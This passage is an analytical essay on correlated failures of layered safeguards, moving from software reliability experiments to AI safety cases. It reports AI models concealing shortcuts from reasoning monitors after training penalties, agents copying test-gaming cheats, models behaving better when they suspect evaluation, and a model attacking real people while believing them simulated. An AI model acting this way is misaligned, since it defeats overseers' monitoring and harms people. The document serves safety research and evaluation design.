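
That is about one demand in 50,000, or five times better than if the layers failed independently. Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming such a negative correlation in a real application, and suggest it may be little more than a mathematical curiosity.

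Making layers different can be worthwhile even if their failures never become negatively correlated. In the example with shared hard cases, the second layer misses about 8% of what gets past the first. A layer that is much worse on its own, failing on 8% of all demands, would be just as useful if its failures were independent of the first layer's. If it failed more often than that, a second layer like the first would be better. Littlewood and colleagues similarly warn that a very different method of developing software may produce programs so unreliable that the difference isn't worth having.

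### Shared causes and the beta factor

Engineers often use a simpler model for equipment, the beta-factor model, which dates from 1975. It assumes that a fraction, β, of each layer's failures comes from shared causes, such as a flood or a manufacturing defect, that disable every layer at once, and that the rest are independent. *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy* (Jones, 2025) reports that shared causes typically account for a tenth of all failures.

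If each layer fails once in 100 demands and β is 10%, a shared cause disables both layers with probability 0.001, and each layer also fails independently with probability 0.009. The probability that both fail is about 0.001 + 0.009², or 0.0011, and almost all of it comes from shared causes. A third layer with the same vulnerability lowers this only to 0.001 + 0.009³, or about 0.0010. Jones concludes that adding more than two or three identical units usually brings little improvement. It helps more to use different technologies and manufacturers, keep the units apart, and avoid shared power and controls.

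The table gives the number of times per million demands that every layer fails.

| Layers | Independent | Shared difficulty | 10% of failures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 829 | 1,081 |
| 3 | 1 | 75 | 1,001 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 7 | 1,000 |

Shared difficulty and shared causes produce similar correlations between two layers, about 0.07 and 0.10, but with three layers the joint failure rates differ by a factor of 13. So an engineer who knows only the correlation between two layers cannot tell whether a third is worth adding. Eckhardt and Lee had a related doubt about an earlier model, because the chance of a shared failure probably varies from input to input, which a single coefficient can't represent.

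The beta factor also describes three or more layers crudely, since a shared cause might disable only two of them. The alpha-factor model can represent these partial failures. O'Connor and Mosleh, in *Extending the Alpha Factor Model*, describe it as one of the most widely adopted models of common-cause failure, with a supporting database from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

### Many attempts

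Some layers face only a few demands a year, but an attacker can create as many as time allows. If each of N independent attempts gets through with probability p, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1−p)^N.

An attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once if the layers' joint failure rate is 0.0001. The chance rises to about 56% if the rate is 0.00083, as it is for layers that share hard cases.

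*Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2025) applies this formula to cyberattacks by AI systems that could each try something different. Lohn finds that a few more layers can make up for an enormous increase in attempts, but the calculation assumes that the layers are independent. In the examples here, a third independent layer would let a defender withstand 100 times as many attempts at the same risk. A third layer would allow only about 11 times as many if the layers share their hard cases, and hardly any more if a tenth of their failures have shared causes.

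The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent. Lohn notes that the attempts in a large automated attack today usually all fail or all succeed, since they repeat the same technique. Suppose, in the shared-difficulty example, that each attacker can make only one kind of request and tries 1,000 variations of it. The tenth of attackers whose requests are hard to stop will almost certainly succeed, and the others will almost certainly fail. An attacker picked at random then has about a 10% chance of succeeding, not 56%. But an attacker who knows which requests are hard to stop, and can vary them enough, needs only 100 attempts to reach 56%.

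Attackers may also learn as they go. Lohn considers an attacker who defeats the layers separately, with each layer staying defeated afterwards. If each layer gives way once in 100 tries, two layers take about 200 attempts and three take about 300. Each extra layer therefore adds about 100 attempts rather than multiplying the number needed.

Layers can still give good protection against such attackers if each attempt might expose the attacker. In one of Lohn's examples, 100,000 attackers face 15 layers, each of which takes about 20 attempts to break, and defenders have a 5% chance of noticing each attempt. The chance that even one attacker gets through undetected is under 5%. This assumes that defenders repair every broken layer once they notice an attacker.

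### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Long before she proposed STAMP, Leveson helped run the best-known test of whether separately written programs fail independently. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, write 27 programs to the same specification. Each program had to read simulated radar signals and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile.

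The students were told not to discuss the project with each other. They received 15 sample inputs with the correct outputs and could also write their own tests. Each finished program then had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not filter out the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson ran all the accepted programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

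The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.0007. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If failures had been independent, there would have been only about 126 such inputs, judging by the test statistic Knight and Leveson report. On two inputs, eight of the 27 programs failed.

Programs from different universities also failed together, so bad habits shared by students at one university can't explain all the joint failures. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them. Used as two layers, they would have been no safer than the Virginia program alone. The correlation between their failures was still only about 0.59, because the Irvine program also failed on 613 other inputs.

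Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, and about half involved more than one program. For example, a program had to check whether three points lay on a straight line, which they do if the angle between them is zero or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the second possibility. As a result, one program failed on 231 inputs, and another failed on 37 of the same inputs.

Having several programs still helped a good deal. On average, a majority vote among three programs failed at a rate of 0.00004, about 17 times less often than a single program. If the programs had failed independently at their measured rates, the rate would have been about 0.000001. Littlewood and colleagues add that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs, so the average is a poor guide to any particular group.

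### The dispute over the experiment

Supporters of N-version programming objected to the experiment, chiefly Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) and three of his former students. A few years later, Knight and Leveson answered them point by point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The critics said the programming process was casual, 200 acceptance tests were too few, and the problem was too small for the programs to differ much. Avizienis conjectured that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before acceptance. A later UCLA experiment with a 64-page specification had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

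Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. The programs went through acceptance tests in addition to the students' own testing. Knight and Leveson had also kept their specification short so that programmers could choose their own methods, whereas UCLA's long specification prescribed algorithms, which left less room for the programs to differ.

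Their best reply was that counting identical faults does not test independence. Two programs can fail on the same input because of different faults, and many of the faults behind the shared failures in their own experiment had seemed unrelated. They could find no sign that the UCLA researchers had tested for independence. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics, John Kelly, did test for it, using 20 programs from four universities, and also found that the failures were not independent (*An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*).

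This evidence refutes the claim that separate teams are enough to make failures independent. Development methods may still affect how often programs fail together, and Knight and Leveson asked for controlled experiments on that question. Both they and their critics had used students, and professional programmers might have produced a different pattern of failures.

Knight and Leveson also gave one of the criticisms too little credit. Mark Joseph argued that a voting system gives a wrong result only if its programs make similar errors, since otherwise they disagree and no wrong answer wins the vote. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no result has also failed. That is true of software an aircraft needs to stay in the air. But their 1986 paper describes a Swedish railway system that turns the signals red when its two programs disagree, so a disagreement may only delay the trains.

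*Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026) says interest in the method has revived because language models have made extra versions easy to write. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) cites two repetitions of the experiment with AI coding agents, which again found substantial shared failure.

### Failure rates that change

The most direct way to allow for dependence is to measure how often the layers fail together, but this takes a lot of testing. According to figures from Littlewood and colleagues, an engineer needs about 46,000 demands without a failure to be 99% confident that a system fails no more than once in 10,000 demands. For a single layer that may fail once in 100 demands, about 460 are enough. Testing each layer separately and multiplying the failure rates therefore takes far fewer tests, but it assumes that the layers fail independently. Butler and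 Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify this assumption at the far lower failure rates that life-critical systems need.

Even a very long test is informative only while the layers keep behaving as they did during the test. All the formulas above describe coinciding failures and need a fixed failure rate for each layer, either overall or for each kind of demand. They can cover some cases where one failure leads to another. In a lecture on risk assessment, Zio (2025) describes cascading failures, in which several components share a load and the loss of one puts more load on the rest. An engineer can represent this by giving the second component a higher failure rate once the first has failed.

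A layer can change another's behaviour without failing, as when one factory inspector begins to rely on a second. Suppose two layers each fail once in 100 demands when a company tests them separately, but once in ten after it installs both, because each relies on the other. Even if those failures are independent, both layers now fail together once in 100 demands, which is no better than either layer alone in the tests. The company would have to measure the failure rates with both layers in use, and again whenever it changed either one.

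## Shared and interacting failures among AI safeguards

Researchers have only recently begun to ask whether AI safeguards fail together, and Dung and Mai knew of no earlier study devoted to the question. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares seven alignment techniques, which are methods for making an AI system behave as its developers intend, and covers seven conditions that might defeat them.

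### Seven techniques and what could defeat them

Three of the techniques train a model on feedback. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and training makes answers like the better-rated ones more likely. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), another model rates the answers according to written principles. In weak-to-strong generalization, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, in the hope that the model will outperform the supervisor.

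Debate and iterated amplification also rely on human supervision. In debate, two models argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into easier ones for weaker models, and a new model learns from the combined result. In representation engineering, researchers find patterns of activity inside a model that are linked to concepts such as honesty, and strengthen or weaken them. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals.

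Dung and Mai call a condition a failure mode if a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing under it. They consider these seven:

- Safety tax: developers are unwilling or unable to pay what the technique costs, for example in lost performance.
- Capability jumps: AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden leaps.
- Deceptive alignment: early in its development, a model begins to pretend that it shares its developers' aims.
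- Collusion: AI systems work together to undermine a technique that uses some of them to check others.
- Emergent misalignment: training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in many other areas.
- Hard evaluation: judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- Dangerous generalization: a model behaves well in training but not in new situations.

In the table, "yes" means that the technique is vulnerable.

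| | RLHF | RLAIF | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering | Iterated amplification | Scientist AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety tax | No | No | No | Unclear | No | Yes | Yes |
| Capability jumps | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Unclear |
| Deceptive alignment | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Collusion | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Unclear |
| Emergent misalignment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
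| Hard evaluation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Dangerous generalization | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization have the same six failure modes. RLHF shares all of them except collusion, which it avoids because all its feedback comes from people. A company that combined these three techniques, which are also the easiest to add to existing training methods, would therefore gain less protection than it would from three techniques with separate failure modes. Scientist AI overlaps least with the others. Its one definite failure mode in the table is the safety tax, which it shares only with iterated amplification.

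Some of the table's entries are less certain than they look. Dung and Mai write in their text that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but their table lists it as prone to neither. They also treat capability jumps as a definite failure mode of Scientist AI in the text but as unclear in the table. Their most practical suggestion is to combine debate with representation engineering, since each resists most of the failures that affect the other. But the table lists both as open to dangerous generalization, and their closing discussion omits this weakness of representation engineering.

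Dung and Mai, who call their analysis "highly exploratory", judged every entry by reasoning about each technique with the help of published research, without testing the techniques side by side. Two techniques with a "yes" in the same row share a weakness, but how often they would fail together depends on how likely the condition is and how badly it affects each of them. A deceptively aligned model, for example, could defeat four of the seven techniques at once, but this shared weakness matters only if such a model arises.

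The safety tax differs from the other problems because it can keep a technique from being used at all, which leaves a layer missing rather than putting a hole in it. A developer also couldn't simply combine all seven techniques, since Scientist AI, for example, needs a new way of building models. Dung and Mai deliberately left out monitoring and safety tests, so of the three safeguards in a typical example (refusal training, an output classifier and account review), their analysis covers only refusal training.

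### Different models with the same blind spots

Researchers have measured whether different models make mistakes on the same cases, which is a narrower question. This matters because developers typically use one advanced AI agent to monitor another, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post by the British government's AI Security Institute. If both agents tend to fail on the same cases, the monitor will miss many of the failures it is meant to catch.

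*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 problems from programming contests. The models wrote solutions in five programming languages and from three styles of prompt. As Knight and Leveson had done with their students' programs, the researchers first discarded any program that failed a few basic tests. Then, for each pair of programs, they compared the number of further tests that both failed with the number expected by chance.

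On ordinary inputs, 66% of pairs failed together significantly more often than expected by chance. On edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows, 72% did.

The researchers also took majority votes among the programs. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for a single program to 0.90 with three programs and 0.91 with five. These gains were only 43% and 44% of what would have been possible if the programs had failed independently. When all three programs came from the same model, voting gave 27% of the possible gain. Asking a model for an unconventional solution made little difference, but choosing a different model helped. With the best pair of models, voting gave 59% of the possible gain with three programs and 69% with five.

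Nogueira and colleagues also read roughly 650 of the faulty programs. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying fault. They relied on overall quantities, such as a grid's dimensions, and ignored how the values were arranged. Two AI checkers could likewise fail different tests and still have the same underlying fault.

These percentages don't apply directly to safeguards, because only one safeguard has to work, not a majority. The calculation of chance failures treats all tests within a group as equally hard, so some of the excess is ordinary shared difficulty, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. The study also left out the largest models of its time.

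It is unclear whether better models will fail more independently. Goel and colleagues, whom Ghanem cites, measured how often models agree on mistakes, adjusted for chance, and found that errors become more similar as models become more capable. They argue that this undermines the use of models to oversee other models. In the programming study, however, the stronger models failed less like the others, apparently because they avoided simple mistakes that the weaker ones shared. The two results may be compatible, since the researchers used different measures. But a developer has no good reason to assume that upgrading both a model and its monitor will make their failures more independent.

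Buying the monitor from another company may not help much either. Ghanem points out that two organizations can have separate staff, managers and budgets, as verification standards require, and still license the same model. Even different models may have been trained on much of the same public text. There is also evidence that models favor their own work when judging, which is a reason not to let a model check itself.

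Safeguards that work in different ways may be less likely to fail together. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, found that AI judges checking the same proposed actions tended to miss the same ones, while a set of fixed rules and a judge failed almost independently.

### A training penalty that hid shortcuts

Safeguards can also interact. Bengio and colleagues warned that training a model against a monitor can make its written reasoning a less reliable guide to what it does, and Google has reported a similar case.

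Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

A monitor that caught every shortcut the model mentioned, and no others, would have missed about one in nine before the penalty and more than one in three afterward. Anyone who looked only at the number of alerts would have thought the model was improving. The penalty was a safeguard meant to make the model behave better, but it damaged a second safeguard that relied on reading what the model wrote. As with the landing software at Warsaw, inspecting the first safeguard alone might not have revealed the danger. Google cites the case as an example of why it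 does not penalize what models write in their reasoning.

Researchers had already produced the same effect on purpose. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, summarizes an experiment in which Baker and colleagues trained agents with a reward that depended partly on a monitor's verdict on their reasoning. Under strong optimization, the agents kept cheating but wrote reasoning that concealed it. Vaid also cites a study in which concealment arose when training penalized only a model's final actions, and then carried over to new tasks. So Google's rule is sensible, but it may not be enough to keep reasoning informative.

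Reasoning can also become less useful to monitors because models need to write less of it. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's research, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The limit for models AISI had tested earlier was about six minutes. In the technical report on the research, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they expected. If a company had three monitors that all read a model's reasoning, all three would get worse at the same time.

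### Cheating that spreads between agents

Vaid's own experiments examined whether AI agents pick up cheating from each other. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task as specified. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated by making the faulty test pass anyway.

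Other agents worked in teams and could read a record of their teammates' submissions. An automated check labeled each submission as accepted or rejected using only the visible tests, including the faulty one, so it accepted cheats and rejected honest work. Of the agents who saw only honest work in the record, 4% cheated, compared with 94% of those who saw an accepted cheat.

The instruction and the automated check were both safeguards. Once the check had wrongly accepted a single cheat, the instruction lost nearly all its effect on the agents who saw the result. Vaid attributes this to agents taking the label as a sign of what was allowed. In support of this, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated after reading only that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and did not see that sentence.

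In another experiment, Vaid used a much better check, an AI reviewer that read the code, and cheating still spread. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but the rejected ones stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents who saw one went on to cheat. The reviewer would have scored almost perfectly if evaluated alone, because that evaluation would not have measured whether other agents learned to cheat from the rejected code.

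The timing of a warning also mattered. Among agents who saw both a cheat and an honest agent's warning about it, 20% went on to cheat when the cheat had no label yet, compared with 82% when the check had already accepted it.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which no work was labeled and each agent saw the code of six neighbors. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But cheating spread on only one of the two problems tested. On the other, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

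The results also depend on the model. Vaid ran most of the experiments with one OpenAI model and planted the first cheat in most of them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did. Anyone who counts a team's agents as separate checks on one another would need to test that particular team with its own shared records.

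### Models that suspect a test

Developers test many safeguards to learn how well they work, but a model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in real use. In one UK AISI test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

Such suspicions would do no harm if the model behaved the same way regardless, but there is less evidence about whether it does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's own audits, in which investigators examined the model's internal activity. The investigators linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how much those choices changed, or in which direction.

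peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried a more direct experiment with two other Anthropic models. In a setting designed to tempt them, Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying that the environment measured agents' behavior, the figure fell to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference, with 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The experiment covered one setting and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the result very tentative.

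If the effect is real, it is a shared cause that can weaken every safeguard based on tests. Suppose a company tests whether a model refuses dangerous requests, audits it in a simulated office and checks whether it tries to deceive a monitor. If the model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, it will pass all three. The company may then take the agreement between the tests as strong evidence of safety, although all three results have the same flaw.

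This is harder to measure than ordinary shared difficulty, because the model may recognize the test cases. Safeguards are less affected if measuring them doesn't depend on how the model behaves in a test. For example, a filter's miss rate on a fixed collection of harmful texts is the same whether or not the model detects that it is being tested.

A model can also mistake real life for a test. During one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models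 from other companies.

Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behavior in a test as important evidence of an alignment failure, even if the model behaved that way because it thought nobody could get hurt. This seems right, since a model that wrongly believes it is in a simulation can do real damage.

### What correlations can and cannot show

A layered picture that includes correlations can represent most of the shared failures. A fault tree could include deceptive alignment and test awareness as common causes, although an engineer would have to estimate the effect of test awareness from something other than ordinary test results. If two models overlook the same cases, an engineer could measure how often they fail together.

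The Google case fits the diagram less well. A monitor failure rate measured before the penalty would have been wrong afterward, and nothing in the diagram would indicate a need to measure it again. An analyst using STAMP would draw training as one control loop, in which scores change the model's behavior, and monitoring as another, in which the model's reasoning is the feedback. If training also affects the reasoning, the two loops connect at that point. The analyst could then ask, before the training run, what the monitor would still be able to detect.

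Some of Vaid's findings could go into a layered calculation as conditional probabilities, such as the chance that an agent cheats when its neighbor has. But the calculation would not explain why more cheating can follow a correct rejection. To explain that, an analyst has to trace how information moves between agents. A submission and its label go into a shared record, other agents read them, and those agents' next submissions go into the same record. An analyst using STPA would also check for wrong timing, which leads directly to the warnings that came too late.

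Vaid's proposed remedies change this flow of information. Vaid proposes that a system label work as accepted only after the work passes tests the agents cannot see, and that an honest agent's warning reach the team before that label does. Vaid also wants researchers to test whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop the spread. A second reviewer would help little, since the first already rejected nearly all of the cheats.

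## How AI safety cases can argue from several safeguards

A developer that uses refusal training, an output classifier and account review may have good evidence about each safeguard. A safety case has to combine that evidence to support a single claim, for example that the risk of misuse is acceptable. The obvious layout puts this claim at the top, a claim about each safeguard beneath it, and test results beneath those.

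When a safety case splits its top claim into a branch for each safeguard, it needs a further step to get from "each safeguard works this well" to "together they work well enough". An author can easily leave that step unwritten. An assumption that the safeguards are independent then tends to go unstated too, because each branch covers only one safeguard and dependence involves at least two.

### Three miss rates, tested apart and together

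In this invented example, a company tests its safeguards with 10,000 dangerous requests. Its model answers 10% of them despite refusal training. Testing the output classifier separately requires a dangerous answer to every request, so the company generates the answers with a version of the model that has no refusal training. The classifier misses 5% of these answers. Account review, tested on the records of users who send such requests, misses 20%. If the safeguards fail independently, all three fail on 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.001 of the requests, or ten in 10,000.

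The company then sends the same requests through the whole system.

| Safeguard | Miss rate alone | Requests left if failures are independent | Miss rate on what reaches it | Requests left in the full test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 1,000 |
| Output classifier | 0.05 | 50 | 0.4 | 400 |
| Account review | 0.2 | 10 | 0.5 | 200 |

The 0.4 and 0.5 are conditional miss rates, meaning the share that a safeguard misses of the cases that have already got past the others. Multiplying conditional rates is always correct, whether or not the safeguards are independent:

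P(all miss) = P(refusal misses) × P(classifier misses, given that refusal missed) × P(review misses, given that both missed)

This comes to 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.02, which is twenty times the first figure.

Each separate test was correct. The classifier still misses 500 of the 10,000 dangerous answers, but 400 of those are answers to the 1,000 requests that the model did not refuse. The company could not have learned about this overlap from either test alone. Perhaps requests disguised as fiction get past both the model's refusals and the classifier.

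A request gets through only if all three safeguards miss it, so the combined miss rate cannot exceed the best safeguard's rate of 0.05. The three separate tests are consistent with any combined rate from zero to 0.05, and they give a developer no evidence for claiming 0.001, which is fifty times lower than the upper limit. Even that limit holds only if each safeguard behaves the same alongside the others as it did alone.

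A fairly small test of the whole system would expose the mistake. Out of 1,000 requests, the company would expect one to get through if the safeguards were independent, and about 20 if they failed together as in the table. If 20 got through, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would be roughly 1.3% to 3.1%. Showing that a rate is as low as 0.1% takes more testing.

A safety case that relies on several safeguards needs conditional miss rates, measured by testing the whole set together. Testing each safeguard separately is still useful for finding out which one to repair.

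### How published cases combine safeguards

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed public example. Its hypothetical developer uses refusal training, classifiers on inputs and outputs, account bans, identity checks, rewards for people who report jailbreaks (ways of getting round the safeguards), and daily retraining on the jailbreaks it learns about. Experts write a set of harmful requests, and a paid red team tries to get the model to answer them while nearly all the safeguards are running.

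The result is the number of hours each red team member needed to get a given number of requests answered. An uplift model, as Clymer and colleagues call it, then uses these hours to estimate how much harm the assistant would add. It starts from how long amateurs would be willing to work on an attack and how likely they would be to succeed after a given time. The safeguards lower the risk by making an attack take longer. The estimate doesn't require multiplying miss rates, because the red team has to get past the combined safeguards.

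Account bans are the main exception. If the company kept banning its own red team, the testers would have less time to look for jailbreaks and the results would be erratic. So instead of banning the testers, the company tells them when it would have done so and adds time to their score. A second red team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks.

This division is sensible because the main test includes the most important dependence between the safeguards. The company bans users mostly for requests and answers that its classifiers have flagged, so a jailbreak that evades the classifiers usually avoids a ban too. The main test counts bans for the attacks the red team used, and only the estimate of how much each ban hinders an attacker comes from elsewhere. The sum could still be wrong if a ban changes what the attacker does next. A banned attacker may give up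 on a promising method, or may work out from the ban what the classifiers flag.

Clymer and colleagues treat attempts as independent in their uplift model, but a universal jailbreak, which works on almost any request, would help everyone who heard of it. They therefore also simulate a deployment in which the safeguards suddenly stop working. With their example settings, the risk takes three months to exceed the limit, so a developer that can respond within one month has time to act. They call the uplift model a toy with highly uncertain parameters, and they accept that this kind of safety case is hard to make for harms that take only a few requests or a few days.

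The daily retraining creates another link between safeguards because the company trains both the assistant and the classifiers on the same jailbreaks. It knows about some of these only because a classifier caught them. If no classifier notices a jailbreak, neither the assistant nor the classifiers will learn from it until somebody reports it or the company finds it online. A red team that tests the whole system will see this effect if it happens to find such a jailbreak.

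Developers' own reports rely more on an overall judgement. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a standard meant to make the company's models harder to use for catastrophic harm. Anthropic's report on its deployment safeguards covers human red-teaming, automated tests, a bug bounty and the company's response to new jailbreaks, then discusses the "Overall Sufficiency of Safeguards" separately. A 2026 risk report from Anthropic also describes mitigations and assesses overall risk in separate parts. *AI hallucinating misleading information*, a LessWrong post about the company's August 2026 risk report, calls the part on chemical and biological weapons less formalised than the part on misalignment.

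When a safety case discusses sufficiency separately, readers at least know where to look for the recombination step. A judgement of sufficiency can allow for dependence between safeguards without a formula, but outsiders can check it only if the developer also reports what the safeguards miss together. The recombination step can be the weak point even when a report contains a lot of evidence. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, reviewed the section on AI that automates research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, with access to some non-public material. It concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low, partly because of problems with the rigour of the overall argument.

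A third approach assigns probabilities to the claims themselves. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined part of a safety case for the claim that an AI system could not help much with cyberattacks. This part had seven components, all of which had to hold. They found that being 95% confident in the whole requires being 99.3% confident in each component, since 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. They doubt that anyone could be that confident about uncertain future events, and a complete case has many more components.

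Barrett and colleagues point out that their result assumes the claims are independent. Because all seven claims must be true, confidence in the whole is higher when the doubts about them coincide. In the extreme case where one mistake would falsify all seven and nothing else would falsify any, that confidence is 99.3%. With safeguards, only one has to work, so confidence is lower when their failures coincide. Assuming independence can therefore understate confidence in one part of a safety case and overstate it in another.

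### When a second line of argument adds little

A developer can also give two separate arguments for the same claim. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security (2025)*, from Google DeepMind, distinguishes a case that a model lacks the ability to cause severe harm from a case that relies on measures to prevent misuse. A cautious developer might argue both that the model probably could not help an attacker much and that, if it could, the safeguards would prevent the misuse.

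Safety engineers call these the legs of an argument, and have used them for decades. The safety case for Sizewell B, a British nuclear power plant, had two legs for the software that shuts down the reactor. Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, explain why one leg may not be enough. Suppose a test would give 99% confidence in a claim if its assumptions were true, but the assessor is only 99% sure of the assumptions. If the assessor cautiously treats the claim as false whenever an assumption is false, the doubt is at most

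0.01 × 0.99 + 0.01 ≈ 0.02

which is twice the original doubt. More tests of the same kind would reduce the first term but not the second, so the doubt can never fall below 1%. An argument with different assumptions might reduce it further.

Two independent arguments that each gave 90% confidence would together give 99%. Bloomfield and Littlewood think such independence is unlikely. They mention a study of physical constants, such as the speed of light, which found that physicists overestimated the accuracy of their values for more than a century, even though many groups were checking one another's work.

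Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, worked out a simplified example in full. The claim is that a piece of software fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000. For the testing leg, engineers run the software on thousands of demands, and an "oracle" checks whether each output is right. For the verification leg, they prove that the program meets its specification. Either leg can mislead, because the oracle may be faulty or the specification may be wrong. The two problems are likely to occur together, since people who misunderstood what the software should do may have got both wrong.

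With one set of plausible numbers, each leg alone leaves a doubt of 0.12 about the claim, and the two together leave 0.045, so the second leg is clearly worth having. But if the legs were independent, the remaining doubt would be 0.12 × 0.12, or about 0.014. Multiplying the two doubts would therefore understate the remaining doubt by a factor of about three.

With other numbers, adding the second leg lowers confidence. The assessor begins with 80% confidence in the claim. A successful proof alone would raise this to 96.6%, and 10,006 tests without a failure would raise it to 99.96%. With both, the assessor's confidence is only 96.7%, so adding the successful proof to the test results increases the doubt from about one in 2,700 to about one in 30.

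This happens because a successful proof can have more than one explanation. The assessor in the example thinks that the software is very unlikely to be perfect, even if the specification is right, and that a proof would almost never succeed for imperfect software, so a successful proof is surprising. Littlewood and Wright cautiously assume that a proof against a wrong specification always succeeds. A wrong specification would therefore explain the success well, and its probability rises from about 0.04% to nearly 4%. If the specification is wrong, the oracle probably is too, and then the 10,006 successful tests are very weak evidence.

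A single leg can have the same effect. In another of their examples, 17,921 tests without a failure lower confidence from 99.6% to 66.8%, because the assessor begins to suspect that the oracle would miss a failure. Littlewood and Wright acknowledge that some of their numbers may not resemble any real expert's beliefs, and they take no position on how often the effect would occur in practice. They also found no standard way to combine two separate arguments into one, so somebody has to work out each time what the legs have in common.

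For AI misuse, both legs could depend on the same list of dangerous requests. If the experts who wrote it overlooked a route to harm, the capability tests will not show that the model can help with that route, and the red team will not try it. Both legs will then look strong because of the same omission. If a long bug bounty ends without a single success, the safeguards may be excellent, or the people attacking them may not have been very good. Clymer and colleagues address this by having their developer hire people with a record of evading safeguards, pay them well for success and give them no shares in the company. Without this evidence about the testers, the test results would be hard to interpret.

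### The same deployment analysed with STPA

STPA, the method Leveson developed for finding unsafe commands before an accident, starts from losses instead of safeguards. For the invented company, one loss is that somebody uses the assistant's help to hurt people, and another is that legitimate users cannot get help they need. The main hazard is that dangerous instructions reach a user who might act on them.

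The analyst turns this into constraints. No dangerous answer may reach a user, and the company must suspend an account before its user can collect a complete set of instructions in harmless-looking pieces. Four controllers help enforce the constraints. The model answers or refuses, and the classifier either lets an answer through or blocks it and flags the account. Reviewers suspend accounts or clear them. A safety team retrains the model and sets the classifier's threshold, which is how suspicious an answer must look before the classifier blocks it.

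| Controller | Unsafe control action | A possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| Output classifier | Does not block a dangerous answer | Some of the traffic never passes through the classifier |
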